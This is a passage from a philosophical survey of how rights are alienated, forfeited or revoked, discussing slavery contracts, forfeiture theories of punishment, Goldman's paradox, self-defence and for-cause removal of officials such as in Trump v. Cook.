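Mill's argument may cover too much. People who join the army or take on a large mortgage also give up future freedom, and we usually think that respect for their freedom is a reason to hold them to the agreement. Mill recognised that his reasoning reached beyond slavery and said that the needs of life limit how far we can apply it. But then the objection to slavery depends on how much liberty a person gives up, and it isn't clear where the limit lies.

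A more basic objection is that respecting someone's liberty may differ from preserving as much of it as possible. In Feinberg's example, a man agrees to become a slave in exchange for a million dollars for a cause he cares about more than his own future freedom. If we void the contract to protect that freedom, we replace his ranking of his aims with our own. Mill could reply that the man bound by the contract thirty years later is in effect a different person, but Mill would then need to explain why the same isn't true of someone still paying off a mortgage.

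Mill's conclusion is easier to accept because it concerns only enforcement. If the law refuses to enforce a slavery contract, the man who signed it can still obey his would-be master every day for the rest of his life. He waives his liberty from day to day, but he can't make the waiver permanent, so he is free to leave whenever he changes his mind.

### Whether a person can transfer her agency

Ellerman thinks that arguments about what people *should* be free to sell miss a simpler point. In Ellerman, *Inalienable Rights*, he argues that nobody can carry out a slavery contract, for reasons that have nothing to do with the price or with how kind the master is. His argument has roughly these steps:

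1. To fulfil a contract to sell or rent something out, a person has to actually transfer it. If I rent you my shovel, you decide how to use it, and you alone are responsible for what you do with it.
2. A slavery contract requires a person to transfer herself in the same way, so that the master makes the decisions and bears the responsibility.
3. She can't do this. She can only do what the master tells her, which means deciding to obey and sharing responsibility for the result.
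4. So she can't fulfil the contract. A legal system that counts her obedience as fulfilment treats a person as a thing, which she hasn't become.
5. The contract is therefore invalid, and her right is inalienable.

Ellerman's main evidence for the third step is how the law treated slaves who committed crimes. He quotes a pre-Civil War Alabama court that held that slaves were persons with respect to crimes but things with respect to civil acts such as making contracts. Slaves had evidently kept their capacity to decide and to be responsible. He also applies the argument to coverture, the old form of marriage in which a wife lost her separate legal personality to her husband. Even if she sincerely consented to this, she was still a responsible adult after the wedding.

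Ellerman accepts that the argument also makes ordinary employment contracts invalid, since an employee can't transfer her agency for an afternoon any more than a slave can for a lifetime. He thinks that employers and employees are jointly responsible for what they produce, and that the law recognizes this only when they commit a crime together. Many readers will take the conclusion about employment contracts as evidence that one of the premises is false.

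The second premise is the most likely to be false. A contract can change people's claims and duties without physically moving anything, as when a landowner sells a field. A would-be slave could say: "I know I'll go on making decisions. I'm giving you the power to impose duties on me and the right to bring me back if I leave." That describes a change in rights, and she can still be a responsible agent after it. A soldier is also responsible for his actions, yet he has a duty to obey most orders.

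Ellerman would probably answer that the rights a person has as a person don't change, because she is still a person. But this adds a moral premise about what those rights depend on, so the conclusion no longer follows from facts about agency alone.

McConnell's account starts from consent instead. If a right is inalienable, even the holder's consent doesn't justify encroaching on it. Applied to slavery, this would mean that if the right to liberty is inalienable, a master who holds someone in bondage wrongs her whatever she has signed, because bondage encroaches on that right. Someone who agrees with Nozick will deny that the right to liberty is inalienable, and a definition of inalienability can't settle that disagreement.

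"Consent" here should probably mean relinquishing a right, not waiving it. Otherwise, a patient with an inalienable right over her own body couldn't agree to an operation. An opponent of slavery contracts needs only this narrower reading.

### Rights that last as long as the person

Byas (2017), in *Rights, Alienation & Forfeiture*, supplies a moral premise of the kind that Ellerman's argument needs. He uses "natural rights" for rights that someone has merely in virtue of being a person. His argument can be put in three steps:

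1. If a person has a right merely in virtue of being a person, she has it for as long as she is a person.
2. She doesn't stop being a person by agreeing to give the right up.
3. So she still has the right after she has agreed, and it is inalienable.

This argument doesn't depend on whether slavery would be bad for her or whether she can transfer her agency. It also doesn't apply to every right. A worker's right to a minimum wage comes from a statute, so if that right is inalienable, it must be for some other reason. The argument comes from a master's thesis. Byas's CV (2026) lists later conference talks on the subject but no journal article, so the argument has probably had less scrutiny than the others discussed here.

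Byas replies to two critics of inalienability, A. John Simmons and A. J. Cohen, who supervised the thesis. Andrew reports that Simmons read Locke as holding that all rights are alienable. On that view, a person can give away a right she has by nature, just as she can sell by the hour a talent for singing that she did not have to earn.

Critics can also challenge the first premise. Suppose a woman inherits a house because she is the eldest daughter, and then sells it. Being the eldest daughter was enough to give her the right to the house, but selling it ended that right, even though she is still the eldest daughter. Perhaps being a person likewise gives everyone a right to liberty that lasts until they give it up.

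Byas can answer that the woman had the house because she was the eldest daughter and hadn't sold it, not *merely* because she was the eldest daughter. This saves the first premise, but makes it true almost by definition. A critic can then say that people have a right to liberty because they are persons who haven't given it up, not merely because they are persons. Byas allows for this to some extent, since he presents his conclusions as applying to natural rights "should such natural rights exist". His argument shows that anyone who believes people have rights merely because they are persons has to accept that those rights are inalienable, but it doesn't show that such rights exist.

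Ordinary waiver is a further difficulty for the view that people have natural rights simply because they are persons. A patient who consents to surgery is still a person while the surgeon operates. If being a person were enough to give her a claim not to be cut, the surgeon would wrong her, and nobody could ever waive a natural right. The obvious solution is that her natural right is a right not to be cut *without her consent*, and she has that right before, during and after the operation.

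But Nozick could describe liberty this way too, as a right not to be enslaved without one's consent. The contractual slave did consent, so his master doesn't violate the right by keeping him. To block this, a defender of Byas's conclusion has to say that the consent must be current, so that the master violates the right if he keeps the slave once the slave wants to leave. That view of liberty is attractive and fits what most people think about surgery and sex, where a person can change her mind at any point. But it doesn't follow from the fact that the right-holder is a person, and someone who thinks that people can bind their future selves will want a separate argument for it.

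## Rights lost through wrongdoing

A person who forfeits a right loses it by doing wrong, without intending to give it up. On the classic view, nobody can give away the right to life, but a murderer forfeits it.

Feinberg once thought it paradoxical to treat the right to life as forfeitable but inalienable, because this seemed to mean that a man who no longer wanted the right could get rid of it only by murdering someone. He later decided that he had been mistaken. Such a law leaves the man no lawful way to end his life, but it doesn't encourage him to kill anybody else. If he is willing to break the law in order to die, suicide is quicker, more certain and less wrong than murder.

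Feinberg describes a forfeitable right as one that its holder must qualify for by behaving properly. If her conduct falls below the required standard, she loses the right whether she likes it or not. A borrower who stops making payments on a car forfeits her right to it, so the wrong needn't be a crime. But a person doesn't forfeit a right merely by making it likely that other people will violate it. Rosebury, in *The Theory of the Offender’s Forfeited Right*, mentions a heroic dissenter whom the state punishes under an unjust law. She may have known that she would go to prison, but the state still wrongs her by sending her there.

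### How forfeiture differs from waiving, overriding and narrow rights

The philosopher Stephen Kershnar, in *A Tale of Two Theories*, argues for forfeiture by elimination. He imagines a world without government in which Al violently attacks Betty. Because of what Al has done, she then strikes him, which hurts for a while but does no lasting damage. Kershnar thinks that Betty does Al no injustice, and most of the people he asked at a public lecture agreed. But Al, like everyone else, started out with a right that others not hit him. Kershnar considers four explanations of what happened to it:

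- Al waived the right. But people waive rights intentionally, and Al neither meant to let Betty hit him nor expected her to.
- Betty overrode the right, as the hiker in the blizzard overrode the cabin owner's. In that case she would owe Al compensation, or at least an apology, and she doesn't seem to owe him either.
- The right never covered this case, because its full content was something like "a right that others not hit Al unless they do so in just punishment or defence". Kershnar finds this unhelpful, since we can't tell whether hitting Al is just until we know what rights he has.
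- Al forfeited the right by attacking Betty. Kershnar accepts this explanation because he thinks the others fail.

The weakest step in Kershnar's argument is his rejection of the narrow right, since he admits that it has the same implications for just punishment as forfeiture does. Rettig, in *Let's forget about forfeiture* (2024), thinks that we should prefer the narrow right. On his account, people have only a qualified right, a right against hard treatment *unless* they do certain things, such as murdering an innocent person. A murderer still loses something, but under the terms of the right itself, much as a tenant loses a flat under a clause in the lease. We therefore don't need a separate principle that wrongdoers forfeit their rights.

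Rosebury objects to this kind of redefinition. Suppose everyone has a right to go wherever she wishes on lawful business. A prisoner can't do this, so we have to add "unless she has properly been imprisoned". But then we are using our views about punishment to decide what the right contains, so we can't use the right to work out when punishment is permissible.

This is a fair criticism, but it applies to forfeiture too. A forfeiture theorist also has to say which acts make people lose their rights, and she can't work that out from the rights alone. On either account, we still need to know why murder changes how others may treat someone and rudeness doesn't.

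### Losing a right at once and becoming liable to lose it

When a man tries to kill someone, he loses his right to life against his victim at that moment, so she can defend herself without first asking anyone to declare the right lost. By contrast, Feinberg's negligent motorist keeps his licence until the state takes it away.

Until the authorities revoke the motorist's licence, a neighbour who confiscates it wrongs him, and the authorities may decide to let him keep it. His case is therefore also one of withdrawal for cause, whereas the attacker loses his right regardless of what anyone decides.

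Someone who commits a crime can lose a moral right at once and a legal right only later. Feinberg reports the view that a murderer loses his moral right to life against the state as soon as he kills. But even where the law allows execution, he keeps his legal right to life until a court convicts and sentences him. People who talk about forfeiture don't always say which right they mean. Rosebury quotes a Florida judge who told a convicted man in 2007 that he had forfeited his right to live under the laws of the state. Rosebury points out that this can mean only that Florida authorises the death penalty for such crimes. The man could accept that and still deny that he had lost any moral right.

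### The forfeiture theory of punishment

Punishment means doing things to people that would normally be seriously wrong, such as taking their money or locking them in a cell. Traditional theories justify this by its purposes, which include deterring crime and giving criminals what they deserve. The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman thinks a good purpose can't be enough. Jailing an innocent man might also deter crime, but it would violate his rights, so we need to know why jailing a guilty man doesn't.

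Wellman set out his answer in an article in 2012 and in the book *Rights Forfeiture and Punishment* (2017). Going by the summary in Dolinko's review of the book, the argument is roughly this:

1. People ordinarily have rights against the hard treatment that punishment involves.
2. Anyone who culpably violates another person's rights, or tries to, forfeits her own right against punishment. She forfeits it to an extent proportionate to the wrong.
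3. Punishing her up to that extent therefore doesn't violate her rights.
4. If it violates nobody's rights, it is permissible.
5. So it is permissible to punish wrongdoers in proportion to what they did.

In Wellman's main example, which Rosebury quotes, Victim and Bystander are eating lunch when Criminal punches Victim in the face and runs off with her briefcase. Before the attack, Victim was permitted to do to Criminal only what she could also do to Bystander. Afterwards, she may treat Criminal in ways she may not treat Bystander. Wellman explains this change by saying that Criminal has forfeited the rights that ruled out such treatment.

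On a weaker version of the theory, forfeiture is necessary for punishment but not sufficient. The philosopher Alan Goldman, for instance, thinks a criminal loses certain rights but that the community may punish her only if this brings some social benefit. *Rights Forfeiture theory*, an overview by Bell and Wellman (2024), discusses both versions. The weaker one is easier to defend, since it doesn't permit pointless punishment, but it needs a separate argument about what punishment achieves.

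### Why wrongdoing would end a right

Wellman's argument depends mainly on the claim that wrongdoers forfeit rights, which he doesn't try to prove. He writes that all arguments have to start somewhere, and he thinks the claim has strong intuitive appeal. Dolinko replies that this begs the question, because Wellman assumes the criminal has lost her rights when he needed to explain why punishing her doesn't violate them. A. John Simmons made a similar complaint in 1991, writing that saying a criminal forfeits her rights seems to add nothing to saying that punishment is justified.

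Rosebury tries to show this by restating the claim without the word "rights", as the claim that we shouldn't make people suffer, except that we may when they have made others suffer. He thinks this view is defensible but not self-evident. Talk of forfeiture makes it sound more obvious than it is, because it suggests that the criminal herself has thrown away her protection and that those who punish her needn't justify what they do.

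*The Unilateral Authority Theory of Punishment* offers one possible explanation, which is that people normally have to respect one another's authority over their own affairs, but a wrongdoer who disregards someone else's authority frees that person from having to respect the wrongdoer's. This appeal to reciprocity probably explains much of the attraction of forfeiture, but it is easier to see how it applies to the victim than to strangers, whose authority the wrongdoer hasn't disregarded.

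Rosebury thinks the most persuasive version of the idea that wrongdoers lose rights is about the right to complain. A man who hits others for no good reason can't consistently object when somebody hits him, because he would be appealing to a rule he ignored. In that sense he has lost the right to complain. But it doesn't follow that anyone may hit him, since other people can still object on his behalf. Rosebury cites the philosopher W. D. Ross, who pointed out that we don't seem to be free to lie to a man just because he has lied to us.

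Clark (2025), in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, distinguishes losing a right from losing what usually comes with it, such as being able to complain or claim compensation when someone infringes it. He applies this distinction to people who only appear dangerous, such as a man who points an unloaded gun at someone as a bluff. If the person he threatens shoots him, one could say that he still had his right not to be shot, because he was harmless, but that he cannot legitimately demand compensation.

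If Clark is right to separate a right from the claim to compensation for its infringement, the compensation test is less reliable than it looked. Kershnar inferred that Betty didn't infringe Al's right partly from the fact that she owes him nothing, but Al may still have the right and have lost only his claim to compensation. The test still seems to work for innocent people like the cabin owner, who have done nothing that could make them lose that claim.

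Rosebury concludes that nobody has a moral right against suffering, and that only legal rights exist. This avoids the problem of explaining how criminals lose such a right. He can still say that it is wrong to hurt people without a good enough reason, but a serious drawback of his view is that he can't say an assault violates the victim's moral right, which is how most people would describe the wrong.

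### Which right, and for how long

On the simplest view of forfeiture, wrongdoers lose the right they violated, so a thief loses property rights and a kidnapper loses liberty. In *The Problem of Punishment* (2008), Boonin objects that a rapist would then forfeit his right not to be raped, and a torturer his right not to be tortured. In other cases the matching punishment would be impossible or useless. Kershnar notes that this view would leave no way to punish a blind man for blinding someone, or a man without a car for stealing one. Rosebury adds that an atheist who destroys a holy book violates a believer's freedom of religion but might not mind losing his own.

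Wellman and Kershnar both reply that the wrongdoer can lose a right equivalent to the one he violated, rather than the same right. A torturer could then forfeit his liberty for many years but keep his right not to be tortured. This avoids permitting barbaric punishments, but the theorist then has to explain what makes two rights equivalent. Rosebury argues that if the match is only vague, we can no longer work out from the violated right which punishment is permissible. He is probably right that forfeiture alone can't determine the sentence for each crime. But that may not be a decisive objection, because every theory of proportionate punishment has trouble explaining how many years in prison match a given crime.

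Boonin also asks how long a wrongdoer loses a right. Suppose a kidnapper holds a man for three days. If the kidnapper forfeits his right to freedom of movement for three days, the state can't jail him for longer, which is too lenient. If he forfeits it permanently, the state can jail him for life, which is too harsh.

Boonin's dilemma leaves out losses that last longer than three days but less than a lifetime. Kershnar thinks the length of the loss depends on how responsible the wrongdoer was, and perhaps on how important a right he infringed and how he infringed it. The harm he caused matters less. On this view, an attempted murderer who misses forfeits more than someone who slaps a stranger who turns out to have haemophilia and dies. A kidnapper usually uses force or fraud as well, which adds to what he forfeits. Kershnar thinks that if a kidnapper uses neither, and just locks the basement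 door while a guest is downstairs, we should give up the intuition that a proportionate sentence would be too light.

This last reply isn't very convincing, because three days locked in a basement by a captor who may never let you out are much worse than three days in a jail with a release date. But that difference also suggests a better answer. The length of a confinement is a poor measure of the wrong, and a better measure can include the terror the kidnapper caused his guest, even without using force.

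Another question is which wrongs make people lose rights. If only illegal acts do, then someone who breaks an unjust law, such as a ban on interracial marriage, forfeits some right. If any moral wrong is enough, the state could punish people for lying to their friends. Kershnar says that people forfeit rights through moral wrongs, but that citizens allow the state to decide which of those wrongs to punish.

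Forfeiture is harder to apply to offences such as driving without a valid registration sticker, since it isn't clear whose rights the driver violates. Wellman answers that everyone owes it to her fellow citizens to obey the law. Dolinko observes that if all such offences violate the same right, they should all receive the same punishment, so driving without a sticker would be punished as severely as statutory rape.

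### Who may harm the wrongdoer

When a burglar forfeits a right, it isn't obvious whether he loses it against his victim, against the state or against everyone. Wellman thinks that anyone may punish him, at least where there is no legitimate state. Where there is one, Wellman uses separate principles of political philosophy to rule out vigilantes. Critics think it absurd for a theory of forfeiture to permit private punishment, but Wellman thinks that such a theory should be neutral between anarchists and people who believe in the state.

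Kershnar thinks the burglar loses his right only against his victim. When two people trade a bicycle, nobody else's property rights change, and he sees no reason why an attack should change the rights of third parties. He also points to the practical problem that if a stranger may punish the burglar first, either the victim loses her chance to punish him or the burglar can suffer several full punishments for one crime.

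On this account, the state may punish because victims transfer their right to punish to the state or let it act for them. Kershnar thinks they probably do this by actual consent, but this is hard to believe of most citizens, who have never agreed to any such thing. He adds that if consent doesn't justify the state's authority, whatever justifies it can also explain how the state comes to exercise the victim's right.

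Wellman's stronger version of the theory also has the uncomfortable consequence that someone may inflict proportionate punishment on a wrongdoer purely for enjoyment. In Dolinko's example, Mary punishes John, who has forfeited his right against punishment, only because she enjoys it, and Wellman has to say that she acts permissibly. He softens this by judging people separately from their acts, so that we can still call Mary a terrible person. He also requires the state to have an important purpose when it punishes. Dolinko doubts that being able to condemn Mary is worth much if nobody may stop her.

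Dolinko also discusses a case about why someone suffers. Lucretia commits a crime and so forfeits her right not to be imprisoned for a year, but nobody suspects her. The authorities need a scapegoat for something else, so they fake evidence and jail her for a year. If only the amount of suffering matters, they haven't violated her rights.

Wellman finds this kind of conclusion hard to accept. He imagines a thug called Butch who slits the throats of random strangers for fun. Butch doesn't know that his latest victim was a killer who had forfeited her right to life. Wellman doesn't think Butch acted permissibly, and he concludes that wrongdoers forfeit only their rights against punishment, not their rights against hard treatment in general. Butch wasn't punishing anyone, so his victim still had her right against him. Lucretia presumably kept her right for the same reason, since the authorities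 weren't responding to anything she had done.

This is a considerable concession, but it makes the theory more plausible. In Hohfeld's terms, the wrongdoer loses a narrow claim and keeps all the others. It also makes Wellman's position very similar to the narrow-rights view, because both now need a detailed statement of when and why others may harm someone.

A related dispute is whether guilty people have a moral right to a fair trial. If a guilty woman has forfeited her right against punishment, a court that jails her without a fair hearing may break the law but doesn't seem to violate any of her moral rights. Gerald Lang rejects this consequence. Wellman's *Clarifying Forfeiture Theory in Response to Dempsey and Lang* (2020) defends his account against Lang and another critic. One possible compromise is that everyone, guilty or not, has a claim against being punished before their guilt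 is properly established. Forfeiting the right against punishment wouldn't by itself end this claim.

### Goldman's paradox of punishment

Goldman argued in *The Paradox of Punishment* (1979) that if wrongdoers forfeit only as much as they took, the state can't punish them enough to deter crime without wronging them. According to *Goldman’s Paradox* (2024), a page of Pomona College lecture notes, he thinks a criminal forfeits the rights she violated or an equivalent set, and keeps the rights she has continued to respect in others. If the state takes more than she forfeited, it wrongs her much as it would wrong an innocent person. But he also thinks punishment is justified only if it has good effects, such as deterring crime.

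Suppose a thief can steal £1,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. If he only has to return the money when caught, his expected loss is £100, so he comes out £900 ahead on average. For the theft to be unprofitable, his loss when caught, multiplied by the chance of capture, has to exceed what he stole. At 10 per cent, he would have to lose more than £10,000, which means returning the £1,000 and paying a fine of more than £9,000.

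| Chance of capture | What the thief must lose if caught, for a £1,000 theft not to pay |
| --- | --- |
| 1 per cent | More than £100,000 |
| 10 per cent | More than £10,000 |
| 25 per cent | More than £4,000 |
| 50 per cent | More than £2,000 |

Goldman would allow a penalty of somewhat more than £1,000, because the victim also suffered the distress of the theft. Returning the money needn't count as punishment, so the thief could perhaps lose £2,000 in all. But even this wouldn't deter theft unless the police catch more than half of all thieves.

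This is a paradox because the state seems to have contradictory duties. To protect the public, it must punish severely enough to deter crime. But it also must not punish that severely, because doing so would take more from criminals than they have forfeited.

One reply is that the thief knew the penalty and chose to risk it. But if this were enough, the state could make any punishment acceptable, even torture for shoplifting, by announcing it in advance. Another reply is that punishing the guilty harshly isn't as bad as harming the innocent, so the state may take more from the thief than he took from his victim. Many people would accept this, and Goldman's equivalence is probably too strict. Pomona College's *Goldman on combined theories* lists other objections that Goldman answers, including the argument that excessive punishment is a lesser evil than vigilante justice.

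Relaxing the limit doesn't fully solve the problem. How much a thief forfeits depends on what he did, but the fine needed to deter theft depends on how good the police are. If half the detectives in a city retire, deterring theft will take a larger fine, even though no thief has done anything worse than before. However we measure forfeiture, it will permit too small a fine if the capture rate is low enough.

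The paradox depends on the empirical premise that proportionate punishments don't deter. The thief in the example cares only about money and calculates correctly. Many real people would fear the shame of a conviction or overestimate their chance of getting caught, so a much smaller penalty might deter them. The state can also try to catch more thieves, or improve social conditions so that fewer people have reason to steal, and Goldman considered both options. Pomona College cites the economist Jennifer Doleac, who concludes from research on crime that raising the chance of capture matters more than making punishments harsher. If so, the conflict may be smaller in practice than it appears from the figures.

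### Losing one right and losing moral standing

On Goldman's view, a thief loses only some of his rights, so a prison guard who steals the thief's watch wrongs him, just as the thief wronged his own victim. On other views, a criminal loses much more.

The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte held the most extreme version of the view that wrongdoers forfeit their rights. Rosebury quotes him as saying that a person who violates any part of the civil contract becomes an outlaw with no rights. Fichte thought that citizens would want to avoid this risk, so they would agree in advance that offenders could stay in society by accepting a suitable punishment. He reverses the usual argument, since the criminal undergoes punishment in order to keep his rights.

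Christopher W. Morris defends a more moderate view in *Punishment and Loss of Moral Standing* (1991). He opens by quoting David Hume, who wrote that the ordinary rules of justice are "suspended for a moment" when society punishes a criminal. As Rosebury explains, Morris thinks that justice is a mutually beneficial convention, and that only people willing to comply with it can claim its protection. These people have full moral standing, so others must treat them with both justice and benevolence, while people who aren't willing to comply have partial standing and are owed only benevolence.

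On Morris's view, a guard who steals a prisoner's watch may be acting unkindly, but it is hard to see how he acts unjustly if the prisoner has lost the protection of justice. Whether the prisoner still has standing in the ordinary sense, as someone to whom others owe duties, depends on whether duties of benevolence are owed to anyone. If a rich man can fail to be charitable without wronging anyone in particular, they may not be, and the prisoner's "partial" standing, as Morris calls it, might then be no standing at all.

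Morris's view has one clear advantage over Wellman's, because it better explains why people lose rights by committing crimes. Someone who refuses to follow the rules of a shared arrangement can't fairly demand its benefits. But it is hard to explain on this view why punishment should be proportionate to the crime. A shoplifter and a murderer both break the rules, and if each loses the protection of justice, something else must explain why the state may jail the murderer for life but not the shoplifter. Perhaps the shoplifter is still willing to follow most of the rules, but then he seems to lose particular protections rather than his standing. Rosebury adds that it is unclear how a community can be benevolent towards someone while deliberately making him suffer.

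Most legal systems seem closer to the view that criminals lose particular rights. Convicted criminals in most countries are still entitled, at least in theory, to protection from violence, which the state would not owe them if they had lost their standing.

### Rights that nobody can forfeit

Byas thinks that some rights can't be forfeited, for the same reason that he thinks natural rights are inalienable. Someone who commits a crime is still a person, just as she is after signing a contract, so she keeps any right that she has just by being a person. Locke could avoid this conclusion because he compared an aggressor to a wild beast, but few people today would say that murderers aren't persons.

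A critic can again reply that people have a right to life because they are persons who haven't attacked anybody. Like Byas, Boonin suggests that people may be unable to forfeit rights that rest on something essential to a person, such as autonomy. Kershnar answers that if only rights against killing and torture are of this kind, that would not rule out fines and many other punishments.

Self-defence is the most obvious difficulty for the view that wrongdoers keep their right to life. Suppose a man attacks a woman with a knife, and she can save herself only by killing him. If he still has his right to life, she seems to violate it. Byas denies that there is a conflict and outlines an account of self-defence that doesn't depend on forfeiture. The simplest such account would limit what the right covers. Everyone would have a right not to be killed unless killing them is necessary to stop them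 attacking someone, and the man would have this same right before, during and after the attack.

Now suppose the woman knocks the knife out of his hand and locks him in a room. He is no longer a threat, and almost everyone would agree that she may not go in and kill him. This is easy to explain on the limited-content account, because killing him is no longer necessary to stop an attack.

If the man forfeited his right to life when he attacked, it is harder to explain why he regains it the moment he loses his knife, even though he hasn't apologised or made amends. Thomson raised this objection to forfeiture, as Ferzan notes in a discussion of self-defence. Thomson also asked why a surgeon may not take the attacker's organs to save other people if he has no right to life.

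A forfeiture theorist can answer by narrowing what the attacker loses. In *Forfeiture and Self-Defense* (2016), Ferzan claims that attackers lose only their claims against injuries that the defender knows will prevent a culpable infringement of rights, rather than "the right to life". Neither stabbing the man in the locked room nor taking his organs would prevent such an infringement, so he never lost his claims against these acts and doesn't need to regain them.

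With this change, the two accounts agree about the disarmed attacker. They can still disagree about an attacker who isn't to blame, such as a man tricked into taking a drug that makes him violent. Rosebury thinks we may strike him down like any other attacker. Because he isn't culpable, he hasn't forfeited anything, but a right that never protected attackers wouldn't protect him either. Thomson, however, thought someone who kills an innocent threat owes compensation. If so, the innocent attacker still had a right against being killed, and the defender justifiably infringed it.

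The accounts also differ about punishing the man in the locked room. Wellman can say that although nobody may now use defensive force against him, he has forfeited his right against punishment, so a court may send him to prison for several years. This sentence is much harder to justify if liberty is a natural right and Byas is correct that nobody can forfeit such rights. A defender of Byas's view could allow the state to hold the man while he remains dangerous, since this is a form of defence, and perhaps to make him compensate the woman. But once he was no longer dangerous, the state would need another reason to keep him locked up, and his deserving it wouldn't be enough.

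## Rights another party may withdraw

A host who lets a friend stay in her spare room can ask him to leave tomorrow, even if he has been a perfect guest. He then loses his right to stay because she has withdrawn it, not because he gave it up or forfeited it by doing wrong.

A revocable right is a claim combined with a liability. Other people owe the holder a duty, but someone has the power to end that duty. The duty remains binding until that person uses the power.

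Some permissions give the holder no claim. Hohfeld (1919), in *Hohfeld on Rights*, quotes a judge who described a licence as merely a permission to do what would otherwise be a trespass. If a guest has only this kind of licence, nobody has a duty to let him in. Most hosts presumably commit themselves to more than that. If a host says "stay until I tell you otherwise" and then bolts the door while her guest is out at dinner, he can fairly complain that she should have told him first. If so, he had a revocable claim against her and not only a liberty.

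### At will, for cause, by expiry and by annulment

A right is revocable at will if another party can withdraw it whatever the holder has done, as the host can. It is revocable for cause if the other party can withdraw it only when a stated condition is met. The right's holder has a liability when the condition is met and an immunity when it isn't. Pino gives as examples an employer's power to fire someone and a worker's immunity from being fired for political reasons. The same worker can have both this immunity and a liability to be fired for other reasons.

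The US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) concerns a post of this kind. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038, over allegations of mortgage fraud. She denies the allegations, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). The court ruled five to four that she could stay in her post while she challenged the removal.

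If the president only had a duty not to remove governors without cause, firing Cook would be wrong but still legally effective, like the sale by Hohfeld's landowner. If he lacks the power to remove governors without cause, she is still a governor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the government argued that any remedy, probably back pay, would have to wait until the litigation ended. But back pay compensates someone for losing a job, and Cook argued that she hadn't lost hers. The court held that judges may order that a governor remain in office during the litigation.

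Cook's right to the post will expire in 2038 if nobody removes her first. Nobody will have to decide to end it then, because it never extended beyond that date. But a party that decides whether to renew an expiring right can have almost as much control over it as over a right it can revoke. Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States run out in 1811, and in 1832 President Jackson vetoed a bill to extend the charter of the Second Bank. Neither Congress nor Jackson had to show that a bank had broken any condition. If an official can refuse for any reason to renew a trader's licence each January, the official can in effect revoke it at will once a year.

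Annulment, in the strict sense, is a finding that someone never validly had the right. Feinberg uses the word more broadly, for any cancellation by the state. Suppose a man gets a driving licence by sending his brother to take the test. If the authorities annul the licence, he was driving without a valid one all along, whereas if they only withdraw it, his earlier journeys were still lawful.

It can be hard to tell whether someone has lost a right or never had it. On the day of the *Cook* decision, the court also ruled on members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the court struck down their protection against removal without cause, which it had upheld in 1935. The court held that the Constitution itself lets the president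 remove them at will, which suggests that Congress never had the power to give them this immunity. But lower courts had treated the protection as valid for ninety years, so for practical purposes the commissioners had it and lost it in 2026.

### Telling withdrawal for cause from forfeiture

An official whom the president removes for fraud and an attacker who loses his right to life both lose something because of what they did. Feinberg says a forfeited right has not been "arbitrarily canceled or withdrawn", but withdrawal for cause isn't arbitrary either. The following four questions better distinguish forfeiture from revocation. They are based on the definitions of the two terms and don't come from Feinberg or another author.

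1. Must the holder have wronged someone, or only have broken the grantor's rule?
2. Does the loss follow from the wrong itself, or does it need the grantor's decision?
3. Who judges the facts?
4. Could the grantor withdraw the right without any fault on the holder's part?

| | Attacker's claim not to be killed by his victim | Motorist's driving licence | Governor's post | Guest's place in the spare room |
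| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong or broken rule? | A wrong to the victim | A broken rule is enough | Conduct that shows unfitness for the post | Neither |
| What ends the right? | The attack | The state's decision | The president's decision | The host's decision |
| Who judges the facts? | Nobody has to | The state, in a proceeding | The president, then a court | Nobody has to |
| Withdrawal without fault? | No, since nobody granted the right | Depends on the law | Unsettled | Yes |

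A grantor can make a right depend on rules that the holder could break without wronging anyone. A host, for example, may ask a guest to leave for wearing shoes indoors. Some American statutes let the president remove officials for "inefficiency" as well as for neglect of duty and malfeasance, and an official can be inefficient without wronging anyone. But if the holder has promised to keep the rule, breaking it is also a wrong, as when a tenant gets a dog after promising his landlord not to.

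In *Cook*, the alleged fraud took place before Cook became a governor, and the victim, if it happened, was presumably a lender. The district court thought such conduct couldn't be "cause" by itself. The Supreme Court didn't settle this, but it held that cause depends at least partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. So removal for cause depends on a person's fitness for a post, whereas forfeiture depends on what the person did and to whom.

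A governor who has given cause for removal keeps her post unless the president decides to remove her. A grantor can instead make the loss automatic, for example by issuing licences that lapse as soon as a court convicts the holder of drink-driving. But the driver loses his licence only because the authorities chose to issue it on those terms, whereas an attacker loses his moral claim against his victim even if nobody has made a rule about it.

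It matters who judges the facts, because a mistaken finding can end a right that someone else has the power to withdraw, but it can't make an innocent person forfeit a moral right. If a woman kills a passer-by whom she reasonably mistakes for an attacker, he hadn't lost his right to life. But if a tribunal wrongly finds a driver negligent and takes away his licence, he breaks the law if he drives, unless and until he wins on appeal.

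To tell whether a right was revoked or forfeited, it often helps most to ask whether the grantor could have withdrawn it even if the holder had done nothing wrong. Suppose a guest breaks a vase and the host asks him to leave. He may feel that he has forfeited his right to stay, but the broken vase only gave her a reason to use a power she already had. The same is true when an employer who can fire a worker at will does so after catching her stealing.

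### The driving licence

Feinberg treats his negligent motorist as forfeiting a right, because the motorist brought the loss on himself. But on most of the four questions, the licence looks more like a right that the state withdraws for cause. The motorist can lose it for injuring a cyclist, or for running a red light on an empty road, which wrongs nobody. Whether he loses it is also, in Feinberg's words, "at the pleasure of the state", and a decision to withdraw it takes effect even if the state has the facts wrong.

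The law determines whether the state can withdraw a driving licence from someone who has done nothing wrong. If the state can also take a licence from a driver who is going blind, negligence is only one of several grounds for withdrawal. The licence is closer to a forfeitable right if the state can act only against drivers who misbehave, although the state must still decide to end it.

Losing a driving licence can therefore involve both forfeiture and revocation. In Hohfeld's terms, a careful driver has a licence and an immunity against losing it. If he drives negligently, he forfeits the immunity at once through his own fault, but he keeps the licence until the state revokes it. A driver who is going blind may lose the same immunity, but he doesn't forfeit it, because he isn't at fault.

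This division into two steps also applies to other withdrawals for cause, and it makes clear what the grantor is responsible for. A worker who arrives late forfeits, at most, her protection against dismissal. The employer then chooses whether to dismiss her or do something else, such as give her a warning. An employer who says she "forfeited her job" leaves out that choice. Even if her lateness gives the employer the power to dismiss her, it doesn't show that using the power is reasonable.

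### Depending on someone else's goodwill

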